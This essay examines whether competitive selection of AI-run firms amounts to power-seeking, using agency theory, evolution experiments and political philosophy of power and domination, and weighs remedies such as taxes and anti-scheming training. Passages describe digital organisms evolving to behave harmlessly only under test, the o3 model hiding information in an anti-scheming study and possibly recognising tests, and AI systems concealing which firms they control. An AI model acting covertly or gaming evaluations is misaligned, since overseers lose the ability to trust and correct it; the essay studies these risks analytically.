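The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.3 if it goes left. If someone starts putting the cheese on the left 90% of the time, and the mouse has enough trials to learn this, it will start going left. It will also change direction if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side. By contrast, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe won't adapt if the pipe gets wider.

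Thermostats are less straightforward. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. The thermostat alone is therefore not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues reach a similar verdict on reinforcement learning. The training process counts, but the finished policy usually doesn't if nobody retrains it, because it can't adapt. (An AI system that could read about the change and respond to it would presumably count.)

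We can try the same experiment on the market. Suppose delegating firms hold 90% of capital when conditions change so that delegating lowers a firm's annual growth by 5 percentage points instead of raising it. Suppose also that no firm changes its methods, so that we can separate selection from managers' foresight. The ratio of delegating firms' capital to other firms' capital then falls as 9·e^(−0.05t), with t in years. The delegating firms' share drops to half in about 44 years and to 10% in about 88.

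The population of firms has adapted even though no single firm has. Each firm is like the thermostat, and the market, meaning the firms and the competition between them, is like the thermostat together with the process that created it. Kenton and colleagues measure how a system responds after it has had time to adjust, and they set no limit on that time, so there is a good case that a market is an agent by their definition. If managers noticed the change and switched back to human control within a year, the result would be evidence about the managers and not about selection.

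*Discovering Agents* also gives a test for telling an agent's goals from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop responding to changes in the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Similarly, if a tax cancelled any effect of AI control on growth, the delegating firms' shares of capital wouldn't change when AI systems took over more of each firm's decisions. So if the market is an agent, its goal is growth, and AI control is at most a means.

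It is less clear that this would be a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that the agents we find depend partly on the variables we include. They discuss an AI system in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good those actions are. A detailed diagram of the system contains two agents and a simpler diagram contains one, and both are accurate. Their method can also wrongly merge separate agents, such as a person and a robot that share a goal.

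If we describe the economy only by its total growth, all the firms may look like parts of one agent. Total growth can't be the goal in general, because selection made the average firm worse off when firms competed by advertising. If we also include each firm's own growth, there may be thousands of agents, or none if the firms can't adapt.

Even if the market is one agent, it doesn't follow that it has power of its own. To calculate the mouse's POWER, we keep the floor and the ice the same and imagine that the mouse wants different things. We can't do this for the market, because what selection favours depends on which firms grow fastest. To give the market a different goal, we would have to change the growth rates, and we would then be describing a different economy.

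Suppose a regulator can use taxes and subsidies to decide whether human-run firms, firms run by X or firms run by Y grow fastest. She can choose among three lasting outcomes, so her POWER is 3/4, and she has it because capital reliably moves to whichever firms she favours. If competition between countries prevents her from setting those taxes, she loses that power, but the market doesn't gain it.

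## Whether selection pursues control as persistently as a seeker would

A market could be hard to stop even if it had no power of its own. Carlsmith singles out power-seekers because they resist correction, so if competition were just as hard to correct, refusing to call it power-seeking might seem like a technicality. Philosophers had a test for this kind of persistence long before anyone applied it to AI.

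### Persistence and plasticity

Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, take the two parts of the test, persistence and plasticity, from the philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the tendency to return to a course after a disturbance. Plasticity is the tendency to reach the same goal from different starting points. A homing torpedo is persistent if it swerves toward a noisy pod of whales, then turns back to its target ship once they have gone. It is also plastic if it finds the ship whether it starts from the south or the west.

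Neither part of the test involves beliefs or desires, so we can apply it to a market. But the test can include things that aren't goal-directed and miss people who are seeking something. A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from wherever you release it, and few people would call it goal-directed. Nagel excluded the ball by requiring internal parts that respond to each other and correct deviations. Someone can also spend years looking for the Holy Grail without getting any closer, because there is no Grail. A person can seek power just as hopelessly, and a test that measures only progress would miss it.

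Lee and McShea measure goal-directedness instead of defining it. They measure persistence by how much more likely than chance a thing is to move toward the goal after a disturbance. They measure plasticity by how much longer its route gets when it starts further away, compared with the route of something that heads straight there. They tried these measures on bacteria swimming up a chemical gradient and on a person following heat. They treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and set no threshold for it.

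The delegating firms meet these standards fairly well. Suppose they hold half of all capital and a government returns four fifths of their holdings to human managers. Their share drops to 10%, but it is back at half 44 years later. If they start from a smaller share, they still reach half, but it takes longer.

| Starting share | Years to reach half |
|---|---|
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 92 |
| 0.1% | 138 |
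| 0.001% | 230 |

Each tenfold cut in the starting share adds roughly 46 years. Only a share of zero is safe, and that safety ends when some firm tries delegating again.

The biologist McShea thinks goal-directed things behave this way because each moves inside a larger "field" that guides it, such as the chemical gradient around a bacterium. For an evolving species, the field is its ecology. White-throated rails from Madagascar once settled on the island of Aldabra, which probably had no predators, and their descendants became flightless. The sea later covered the island and wiped them out. When the island re-emerged, rails from Madagascar settled there again, and their descendants also became flightless.

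McShea counts this as goal-directed. He thinks most of the large-scale trends biologists have proposed, such as increasing body size, would count too, if they really happened and something physical like selection guided them. He doesn't think evolution has intentions, and he accepts that the ball in the bowl is goal-directed to a small degree. A sense of "goal-directed" that includes the ball is too weak to support calling a market power-seeking, even if we treat profit opportunities as the field that guides capital.

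In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint proposes a similar idea for AI. An optimising system moves toward a small set of target states from a much wider set of starting states, and keeps doing so despite disturbances. The ball qualifies, and so does a tree, which can grow back after someone cuts it off at the base. A satellite doesn't, because it stays in its new orbit after a push.

Flint also asks which disturbances a system can withstand. If you build a barrier across the side of a valley, a ball rolling down will stop at the barrier. If the valley also contains a robot designed to get the ball to the bottom, the robot will lift the ball over. Both systems are persistent, but the one with the robot can get past many more kinds of barrier. To compare a market with a seeker, we therefore need to know which kinds selection can get past.

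### Bacteria on a giant plate

Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, set up a series of antibiotic barriers for *E. coli*. They filled dishes 120 cm long and 60 cm wide with agar, a jelly that bacteria grow in, and added more antibiotic to each section toward the middle. A soft top layer let the bacteria swim. The outer sections contained no drug. In the trimethoprim dish, the next four sections inward contained 3, 30, 300 and 3,000 times the dose that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing. In the ciprofloxacin dish, the doses ran from 20 to 20,000 times that level.

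The bacteria spread until they reached a dose they couldn't grow in. Then a mutant at the edge got through, and its descendants spread across the next section until a higher dose stopped them too. They reached the highest dose of trimethoprim in 10 days and of ciprofloxacin in 12. Bacteria from the highest-dose sections could withstand about 10,000 times as much trimethoprim, or 100,000 times as much ciprofloxacin, as their ancestors.

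Selection shows plasticity here as well. *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance* describes a later plate on which *E. coli* reached the highest dose of ampicillin within nine days. As the title indicates, some routes to resistance relied on beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks down the drug, and others didn't.

The bacteria's spread requires only mutation and differences in survival, although it looks like an army that halts at each wall until it finds a way through. Unlike such an army, the bacteria can be stopped for good if the first increase in dose is large enough. When Baym and colleagues placed the drug-free section right next to the highest dose, the bacteria never adapted to it. They did adapt when a section with a moderate dose lay in between, though a middle dose that was too high slowed or stopped them.

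A middle step helps a lot, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a cell needs two mutations to survive the top dose, each mutation occurs in one cell in ten million, and a section holds a billion cells. About 100 cells will have the first mutation, but the chance that any cell has both is about 1 in 100,000. If the first mutation is enough to survive in the middle section, a single cell that has it can move in and multiply to a billion. About 100 of its descendants will then have the second mutation.

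The best-adapted bacteria also often failed to advance. Many resistant lineages grew poorly at first, and later mutations restored their growth, often making them more resistant than the bacteria at the front. But these improved mutants usually appeared behind the front, where their neighbours had already used up the food, so they stayed there. When the researchers moved three of them ahead of the front, all three grew in a dose that stopped the front. A seeker that knew about these mutants would have moved them forward much earlier.

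### Organisms that played dead

Selection can also produce something that looks like deceit. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of researchers' anecdotes, describes an experiment by Charles Ofria on digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Ofria wanted to study how they coped with harmful mutations without their also getting faster at copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

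Copying speeds stayed level for a while and then started to rise. Ofria discovered that he had been using the same inputs in every test. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they seemed harmless.

This probably began when a mutation happened to make a program halt on the test inputs. The program passed because a program that doesn't copy itself can't copy faster than its parent. Other lineages lost every improvement in speed, but this program's descendants could become faster and still pass, without any program having to know that it was in a test.

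Ofria next gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but the organisms kept getting faster, because they now performed speed-boosting tasks only some of the time. An organism that did such a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and could benefit from the task afterwards. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and deleting, in real time, any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

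Living bacteria can also "play dead" by going dormant. *Phenotypic-dependent variability and the emergence of tolerance in bacterial populations* (Camacho Mateu, Sireci and Muñoz, 2021) describes an experiment in which *E. coli* spent the first three, five or eight hours of each 23-hour cycle in a very high dose of ampicillin. The drug kills dividing cells, so dormant cells survive it. After roughly ten cycles, the average time that cells stayed dormant had come to match the length of the exposure.

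Cells that woke too early died, and cells that woke late had less time to multiply. This is enough to explain why waking times matched the timetable, without supposing that the bacteria had learned it. Some cells still slept far longer than the timetable required.

### What selection can't do in advance

We should expect Ofria's organisms and a scheming AI to behave differently on their first test, even if they might behave identically on their hundredth. Before Ofria started testing, a program that halted on his chosen inputs would have had no advantage, so it could have become common only by luck. A planner that had read about the test could pass it the first time. The first result of a new test is therefore more trustworthy for a product of blind selection than for a planner, as long as the population doesn't already include variants that pass by chance.

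Selection also can't favor a trait that lowers fitness now because it will raise fitness later. Clune, Misevic and colleagues showed this with digital organisms in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation* (2008). They first held the mutation rate at 15 different levels, and after about 15,000 generations the fittest populations were those with about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation.

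Then they let the mutation rate itself evolve. Whether it started at 10 or at 0.001, it ended far below the best rate, and the populations were orders of magnitude less fit. Those that started at 10 passed through the best rate on their way down.

This happens because most mutations that have any effect are harmful, so a high rate does harm immediately, while its benefits come later. Clune and colleagues made organisms with the best long-run rate compete against otherwise identical organisms that never mutated. The non-mutating organisms won all 50 contests, each in fewer than 40 generations, although they could not adapt any further. In a simpler setting where organisms never had to get worse before they could get better, evolution did find mutation rates close to the best one.

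Luck can sometimes make up for selection's lack of foresight. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared ordinary populations of digital organisms with populations that weren't allowed any harmful mutations. The ordinary populations became fitter because some harmful mutations became useful in combination with later ones. So a population can cross a fitness valley that selection would keep it out of, but only if the harmful mutation survives long enough to combine with a later one.

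Markets involve more foresight than this because investors and managers can plan ahead, but in the delegating economy they plan for profit, not for AI control.

### Trying to stop it

These limits matter to a regulator who wants to keep people in charge of the delegating firms. Early warning of a rule, such as the cap on AI-controlled capital that a government announces ten years ahead, helps only those who can plan for it.

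The plate experiment also suggests that tightening a rule in small steps may be a mistake. Firms that could get around one step would have time to grow before the next. A strict rule from the start might leave no firm able to get around it. This is only an analogy, and a sudden rule might do other harm, such as bankrupting firms that would have complied with a gradual one.

Inspections would need to change over time, because if inspectors ask the same questions every year, firms whose answers happen to satisfy them will survive more often, whether or not people make the decisions. Ofria's experience suggests that the regulator should look at what firms do in ordinary business rather than how they perform during an inspection.

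Continuous pressure can work even if it never removes the cause. Suppose the regulator returns a fraction c of the delegating firms' capital to human control each year. The growth equation becomes

dx/dt = s·x(1 − x) − c·x

If c is below the advantage s, the delegating firms' share of capital settles at 1 − c/s. For example, if s is 5 points and c is 3% a year, they end up with 40%. If she returns 5% or more a year, their share falls toward zero. But if she stops, their share starts growing again, because the advantage hasn't changed.

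In one way, selection is harder to stop than a planner. Flint points out that adding a robot to the valley adds new ways for the system to fail, since cutting a wire or changing a single bit of the robot's code might disable it or reverse its goal. Similarly, a plot may end if its leader is arrested. A tree has no separate part that does the optimising, so there is no such part to attack. Competition is more like the tree, because if the largest delegating firm is closed, its customers go to the next largest.

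### Whether competition gets past a refusal

Critch's idea of an agent-agnostic process implies that competition could keep automation going even if any one firm or state refused to automate. In the worked example, a single firm's refusal makes hardly any difference, while a country's refusal matters more, but perhaps less than its government would hope.

Suppose two countries each have half of the world's capital, and delegating firms hold 1% of the capital in each. One country bans delegation and puts people back in charge of its delegating firms. Delegating firms, now all in the other country, then start with 0.5% of the world's capital instead of 1%, so they take about 106 years to reach half instead of 92.

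By then, the country with the ban has about a quarter of the world's capital instead of half, but competition hasn't made it lift the ban. Its people are as rich as they would have been if nobody had ever delegated, and they still decide what all of their capital is for. Whether they later give in depends on things the equation leaves out, such as whether the richer country threatens them militarily or their own investors move abroad.

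Banning domestic firms from delegating in almost every country may also only cause delay, but adding trade restrictions could make the ban succeed. If the ban leaves delegating firms with only 0.001% of the world's capital, in one small haven, they still reach half in 230 years. That result is a reason to doubt the assumptions, because a tiny country's firms could hardly grow that much without customers elsewhere. If other countries refused to trade with them and this lowered their growth by 6 percentage points a year, their 5-point advantage would become a 1-point disadvantage, and their share would shrink.

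### People who push back

Whether countries would agree to such restrictions is a political question. Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks writers on gradual disempowerment have neglected the politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, he argues that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes disempowerment worse but leave out feedback that would slow it.

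He expects people who lose jobs or autonomy to organise against AI, and people whose living depends on it to organise in its defence. He also draws on the psychological theory of reactance, which holds that people try to restore freedoms they feel are under threat. An AI system that closely supervises people might therefore provoke resistance because it works so well. He thinks the United States, China and the European Union, with their different institutions, will adopt AI at different speeds and in different ways.

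The example with two countries suggests that differences between countries wouldn't be enough. Jedlička's case is stronger on mobilisation, because organised movements could lead many countries to act together. His main precedents are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the early 1830s, in which rioters destroyed threshing machines. They show that people sometimes resist disruptive technology. But as he acknowledges, such revolts often had only a short-lived direct impact, and he gives no example of a movement that permanently halted a technology favoured by competition.

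Two failed revolts are weak evidence that every attempt would fail. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better able to organise than earlier workers. Hollywood writers, for example, have already used a strike to demand rules on AI. Governments can also redirect a technology without stopping it. Nobody was proposing to abandon railways when Britain's Gauge Act of 1846 settled a dispute between railway companies over how far apart to lay their rails.

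Kulveit and colleagues suggest that future revolts may achieve less because a state with AI-run security forces may not need soldiers who could refuse orders. Jedlička mentions this assumption but doesn't refute it. He allows that suppressing a revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before any unrest interrupts it.

His point about anticipation is the most useful one for comparing selection with a seeker. He uses "social singularity" for the moment when people's reactions to the AI they expect become strong enough to redirect its development. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and so make it fail. People can organise against an AI-run economy decades before it exists, but a selection process can't respond until their opposition changes which firms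 succeed. Companies that expect to profit from such an economy can respond much sooner, by lobbying against proposed restrictions.

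## What the label decides about responsibility and remedies

People who organise against an AI-run economy need someone to make demands of. They may want to treat the market as their opponent if it is seeking power, but if nothing is, they may wonder whether anyone has wronged them. Political theorists have argued for decades about whether anyone is wronged in such cases, mostly in debates about wages and wealth.

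### Whether an unintended outcome can be unjust

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *Law, Legislation and Liberty* that market outcomes are neither just nor unjust. In a passage that *Hayek on Social Justice* reproduces, he admits that many of them would be very unjust if somebody had deliberately assigned them to particular people. He thinks it is absurd to demand justice from the process because nobody assigned the outcomes this way, and when market institutions first appeared, nobody intended or foresaw their effects on particular people. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 84* quotes a further reason, that the results depend on many circumstances that nobody knows in full.

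Hayek assumes that an injustice requires someone who acts unjustly. Mulgan (2015) illustrates this with Agamemnon, who divided the spoils of war at Troy and kept the best slave-girl for himself. Achilles could complain of injustice because Agamemnon had decided who got what. Econlib gives the opposite case of the playwright Ödön von Horváth, who died when a branch fell on him during a thunderstorm on the Champs-Élysées. His death was terrible luck but not an injustice, because nobody had acted unjustly.

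By this reasoning, people in the delegating economy suffer no injustice when they lose control of it. Calling the market power-seeking wouldn't change that unless the market could have decided otherwise. Treating the market as if it had beliefs and goals, which Dennett calls the intentional stance, may help us predict it, but it doesn't give those people anyone to complain to.

Hayek's argument seems weaker for AI control than for wages, because people can see the loss of control coming. The growth equation gives the delegating firms' share decades ahead. He could reply that we still can't predict from it which manager will lose her job, and he was talking about effects on particular people. But if humanity as a whole loses control of the economy, each of us can foresee being among the losers.

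He also says that people allowed market institutions to continue because they improved nearly everyone's prospects. So people do decide whether to keep the market's rules, and their reason for keeping them might stop applying. Haeffele and Storr say that a thorough critique of social justice has to answer the claim that rules can produce injustice when they predictably favour some groups over others. If a government taxes wages but not software, legislators can predict that this will help the delegating firms, and we can call the tax unjust without judging whether the market is just. Similarly, we could ask whether the city should have pruned the tree, even though nobody blames the tree for Horváth's death.

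### Getting what you want without power

Somebody may have become powerful even if nobody in the delegating economy acted unjustly. The political theorist Brian Barry thought we often mistake luck for power. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) explains that he defines luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness as how much that probability rises if you try. The more opposition you can overcome, the more power you have.

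Suppose an AI system wants to run a firm's purchasing. If the managers like the idea, it might have a 90% chance of getting the job without doing anything and a 95% chance if it asks. That makes it very lucky but not very decisive. Whether it is powerful depends on what it could do if the managers disliked the idea. If asking would only raise its chance from 5% to 6%, it was only lucky. If it could still raise its chance to 80%, perhaps by persuading or threatening them, it is powerful.

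The political scientist Keith Dowding added the idea of systematic luck, which is when a group regularly gets what it wants without acting because of how society is arranged. His main example is capitalists, who don't have to stop a move to socialism because governments need to win the next election and won't risk one. He told New Philosopher that systematic luck comes from the structure of resources and preferences, so it is closer to destiny than to the luck of a coin toss.

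Dowding also insists that only agents have power. Identifying who has power within a structure doesn't show that the structure itself has power. He would therefore deny that the market in the delegating economy is powerful, whatever its effects on people.

To tell luck from power, he looks at whether a group can respond when someone challenges its interests. A group that is only lucky can't. In the original example, a manager can switch off her firm's AI system and the system can't stop her, so it has no power to keep its position. Strictly speaking, it isn't lucky either, because it doesn't want control. The company that sells the software does want firms to delegate, so it is systematically lucky. If it can also get a government to drop a proposed cap on AI-controlled capital, it is powerful as well.

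Lukes and Haglund think this test misses a lot of power. Politicians depend on capitalists to keep the economy going, so capitalists can constrain a government just by running their businesses as usual. Barry (2003), in *Capitalists Rule. OK?*, similarly argues that we can deny that capitalists collectively have power over governments only by arbitrarily limiting the word "power".

Lukes and Haglund also object that talk of luck takes inequality out of politics. They take the large differences in income distribution and welfare provision between Scandinavia and other capitalist countries as evidence that political choices affect how much power capitalists have. Even if a particular person is lucky to occupy a powerful position, we can still ask why the position exists.

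Their objection makes the AI systems harder to classify. A manager who would like to make her own decisions again may leave the software on because her firm would otherwise fall behind. The software constrains her just by doing its job, much as capitalists constrain politicians. But capitalists can also choose to invest elsewhere, whereas a system with no aims beyond its task wouldn't choose to withdraw its work. Its supplier might withdraw it, so if anyone has power over the manager, the supplier seems a better candidate than the software.

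### Strategies without a strategist

Barry and Dowding both treat power as something that particular people or groups have. The French philosopher Michel Foucault disagreed. In *The Deployment of Sexuality*, part of the first volume of his *History of Sexuality* (1976), he argues that people exercise power from countless points, in unequal and changing relationships, rather than acquiring or holding it.

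Foucault describes power relations as "both intentional and nonsubjective". They are intentional because people always exercise power with aims, which they often state openly. They are nonsubjective because no person or group directs the whole network, not even the government or the people who make the most important economic decisions. Local tactics spread, support each other and eventually form a general strategy. We can work out the aims of this strategy, though often nobody invented it.

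One of his examples is the family. He denies that a father represented the state at home or that the family was a small copy of society. But the way families worked meant they could support much larger campaigns, such as attempts to control the birth rate.

In the delegating economy, one manager might buy AI software to cut costs. A bank might offer cheaper loans to firms whose decisions it can check automatically, and a business school might close its course on purchasing because fewer students apply. Each could explain their own choice, but together these choices make it harder for people to take decisions back from AI, and someone looking at the result might see a strategy for excluding humans.

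Foucault is more helpful than Dennett here in one way, because he starts from the aims that people really have. It is less clear what justifies attributing a further aim to the strategy as a whole. The manager, the bank and the school would all reverse course if that became profitable, so we could just as easily describe a strategy for making money. Foucault says that such a strategy looks like a single deliberate policy in retrospect, which is a reason to be careful about reading the exclusion of humans back into decisions made for other purposes.

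He also thinks that resistance exists wherever power does and is just as scattered. If he is right, protesters in the delegating economy have no headquarters to occupy, but they could still pressure the bank or the business school.

### Whether a market can dominate people

Some political theorists think the main wrong that power makes possible is domination. In the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party), you are dominated if someone can interfere in your choices as they please, even if they never do, so a slave with a kind master is still dominated.

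The philosopher Philip Pettit argued in *Republicanism* (1997) that only an agent can dominate. The agent can be a person, a group or a corporation, but not a system. He wanted to distinguish protection against what other people may try to do to you from protection against bad luck, scarcity and your own limitations. If obstacles that nobody intended counted as interference, this distinction would disappear. Frank Lovett, another republican theorist, also holds that domination requires a person or group with arbitrary power. Laws may give a slave owner his power, but the owner is still the one dominating the slave.

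In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit still asks who might dominate whom. He calls domination between citizens horizontal and treats the state's relations with its citizens as a separate, vertical question. But he also says that after 1997 he introduced or clarified a distinction between agential and structural domination.

Søren Mau, a Marxist philosopher, thinks that looking for a dominator misses how capitalism works. *The Mute Compulsion of Economic Relations* (Mau 2021) defines power as the ability to make people do things. Violence does this by acting on their bodies, ideology by acting on how they think, and economic power by changing their surroundings so that they have to act in a certain way to live. A worker who owns nothing can leave any particular employer, but she can't leave all of them.

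Mau argues that employers are also under compulsion. Competition sets standards for cost and speed, and a firm that can't meet them eventually closes. He describes the market as transmitting commands rather than information. When a falling price forces a firm to change what it does, there may be no particular person who exercised that power over it.

*What Is the Wrong of Capitalism?* (Cordelli 2025) describes a similar argument from a 2016 book by the political theorist William Clare Roberts. On this account, market forces are the combined preferences of everyone who buys and sells. Each producer is subject to them, but nobody has to consult her or justify the result. People also lose the ability to take responsibility for their economic lives, because competition leaves them few alternatives, they can't foresee the combined effect of their choices, and anyone who refuses to go along will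 be replaced.

Roberts is right that the market can pressure someone without anyone threatening her. His *Under Capitalism, We're All Dominated by the Invisible Threads of the Market* (Jacobin, 2023), a review of Mau's book, points out that a firm will cut costs because some competitor might do so first, even if none is about to. Managers in the delegating economy might therefore hand over decisions before any rival has gained from doing so.

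Cordelli argues that the idea of impersonal domination is probably incoherent. If domination means being subject to someone's arbitrary will, a market can't dominate because it has no will. If it means being subject to arbitrary power, we need to explain why a hurricane doesn't dominate the people in its path. A plausible answer is that domination involves unequal social status, as when sexist norms put women below men. But the price mechanism has no status, and everyone is subject to it.

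Cordelli adds that even if the market did dominate people, it wouldn't do so unjustly. Roberts thinks the market prevents people from being responsible for what they jointly bring about. But then nobody is responsible for the domination either, so it is no more unjust than a hurricane. At most, people could act unjustly by failing to deal with the damage. One could blame the state for supporting the market, but Cordelli doubts any single state can control capitalism. And if the state dominates people, we all dominate each other as citizens, which isn't what republicans wanted to say.

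Cordelli seems right that a market has no will, and this matters if domination means being at someone's mercy. The claim that everyone is subject to the market is less reassuring in the delegating economy, where shareholders, unlike people who depend on wages, can live off AI-run firms. But this difference may show only that the economy is unequal.

On Pettit's view, then, the people in the original example can lose control without anyone dominating them. But if thousands of firms depended on one supplier that could alter or withdraw its software whenever it liked, the supplier would dominate them even if it had never done so. Jacobin makes the same point with the example of someone who keeps a gun in his desk and is beyond the reach of the law. People will do what he wants even if he asks very politely.

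On the view Mau and Roberts share, the market dominates managers in both kinds of firm, but it already did before any of them delegated. AI may still make the domination worse. Jacobin says power over people isn't domination if it responds to their needs and interests. If people lose their wages to AI and have little left to spend, the market may stop responding to them, even though firms compete as before.

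Cordelli prefers to describe the wrong of capitalism as alienation. Investors decide what to build according to what they expect to be profitable, so citizens have no collective control over their future and can't see their society as something they made. Alienation describes the delegating economy better than domination does, because it doesn't require anyone to control anyone else. In her account, though, people are alienated even when human investors make all the decisions. Delegation would go further, because humans would no longer make even the private decisions.

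### Responsibility without a culprit

Calling the market power-seeking could give people an excuse. A minister who doesn't want to regulate AI-run firms might say the market will gain power whatever she does. But legislators write the laws on property, tax and competition, and they could write different ones. Some firms pay lobbyists to keep the laws as they are.

Looking for a culprit can also go wrong. Dowding calls the assumption that powerful people must be stopping the powerless the "blame fallacy". Official investigators looking into the delegating economy might interview thousands of managers and find that they were all just trying to keep up. If the investigators assumed that every harm must have a wrongdoer, they would have to accuse some managers unfairly or report that nothing had gone wrong.

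In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the philosopher Iris Marion Young offers a way to avoid both mistakes. She describes Sandy, a single mother who has to move because a developer is converting her building. Sandy can't find an affordable flat near her job, so she buys a car and looks further away. She finds a suitable flat, but the landlord wants three months' rent in advance and she has spent her savings on the car. She and her children may become homeless, although nobody she has dealt with has broken the law or treated her badly.

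Young calls this structural injustice. It happens when many people, mostly following accepted rules, together put a large group at risk of domination or deprivation while others benefit. She thinks everyone whose actions contribute to it shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is mostly about the future, and people can meet it only by acting together. It differs from blame, which singles out wrongdoers for past actions.

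This answers part of Cordelli's worry about hurricanes. Perhaps nobody is to blame for what a market has done so far, but people keep it going through their everyday choices, and they can act together to change its rules. A manager in the delegating economy can't do much alone, because her firm will fall behind its competitors if she stops delegating. But she can support an industry agreement or a law that would bind those competitors too.

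If everyone is responsible, each person may wait for others to act. Young therefore suggests considering how much power each person has over the process, how much they benefit from it, how much interest they have in changing it, and whether they belong to a group that can act together. Legislators have more power than managers, and shareholders in delegating firms benefit more than their customers. Displaced workers may have little power and be blameless, but Young thinks they share responsibility too, which some readers will find harsh. Young's reason is that they have the most interest in change and may know best what needs changing.

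Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's book, objects that Young excuses people too easily. She argues that if someone has a responsibility to act and does nothing for ten years, we should be able to blame her for that inaction. That seems right. A manager who delegates because her rivals do may be blameless, but this defence is weaker if she later helps defeat a rule that would have bound them all.

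Young's account applies whether or not the market seeks power, but it requires judging that the outcome is unjust, which Hayek would reject, and it requires that people can still change the rules. Mau gives a reason to worry about the second condition, arguing that capital reorganises production in ways that make capitalism harder to leave, for example by spreading supply chains so widely that no region can supply itself. Firms that delegate might similarly lose the staff who know how to run them.

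### Correcting systems or changing what competition rewards

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* describes two kinds of remedy. One is to make sure AI systems and other agents strongly prefer not to push humans aside. The other is to reduce competitive pressure to a tolerable level and help companies and governments cooperate. Critch calls both "arguably necessary", though he says more work is needed to decide what level is tolerable.

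Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI make a proposal of the first kind in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained models to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. In their tests, OpenAI's o3 model took covert actions, such as hiding relevant information, 13% of the time before this training and 0.4% afterwards. The researchers couldn't rule out that the models behaved better partly because they recognised that they were being tested.

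*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) proposes a remedy of the second kind, a progressive tax on AI revenue that would give people more resources and subsidise human participation in important sectors.

In the worked example, the AI systems don't deceive anyone or want control, so training them to be more honest, as the first remedy does, leaves their firms' 5-point advantage unchanged. If the training also made the systems slower or more expensive, managers would have a reason to buy systems without it.

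The effect of a tax depends on who gets the money. Suppose the government takes a fraction τ of the delegating firms' capital each year, which is simpler than taxing revenue. If it spends the money in ways that help neither group of firms, the advantage falls from s to s − τ. If it gives the money to human-run firms, the effect is the same as when a regulator returned some of the delegating firms' capital to human control every year. With s at 5 points and a starting share of 1%, these two uses of the money produce very different results.

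| Annual tax | Delegating firms' share if the money goes elsewhere | Their share if human-run firms get the money |
|---|---|---|
| None | Reaches half in 92 years | Reaches half in 92 years |
| 3% | Reaches half in 230 years | Settles at 40% |
| 4% | Reaches half in 460 years | Settles at 20% |
| 5% | Stays at 1% | Shrinks toward zero |

A 3% tax without the subsidy only delays the shift. With the subsidy, human-run firms receive more as the delegating firms grow, which eventually cancels out the delegating firms' advantage. So the subsidy may matter more than the tax. Officials would also need a way to tell which firms people really run, since every firm would want to claim the subsidy.

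People who hold different views of power-seeking should expect different things from these remedies. On Carlsmith's view, correcting the aims of AI systems could be enough to stop them from seeking power. AI systems could still end up in control of the delegating economy, but he could say that this wouldn't count as power-seeking.

Someone who treats the market as an agent would expect it to get around well-behaved systems, perhaps by favouring firms that don't use them. They should expect that only changing what the market rewards would be enough, since this is the closest anyone can come to changing its goals. A purely behavioural definition of power-seeking doesn't favour this remedy over making systems behave well. Any remedy that stops control from building up will do, and we would have to measure who controls what to find out whether it had worked.

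Kulveit and colleagues, who prefer a different name, think people could lose control even if every AI system did what its users asked, so they wouldn't expect the first remedy to be enough. Christiano doesn't share their preference for a new name, and his exchange with Critch suggests he would expect much more from that remedy, because he seems to think systems that stayed loyal to their owners would look after them even under heavy competition.

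For the delegating economy as described, the tax and subsidy are clearly the better remedy, because the problem is the advantage delegating firms have, not anyone's aims. But they would also give people a reason to seek power. Owners of the delegating firms would gain by getting the tax repealed, and AI systems that sought control would gain by hiding which firms they ran. To keep the tax working, the government would then need to correct, or at least detect, those systems' aims.
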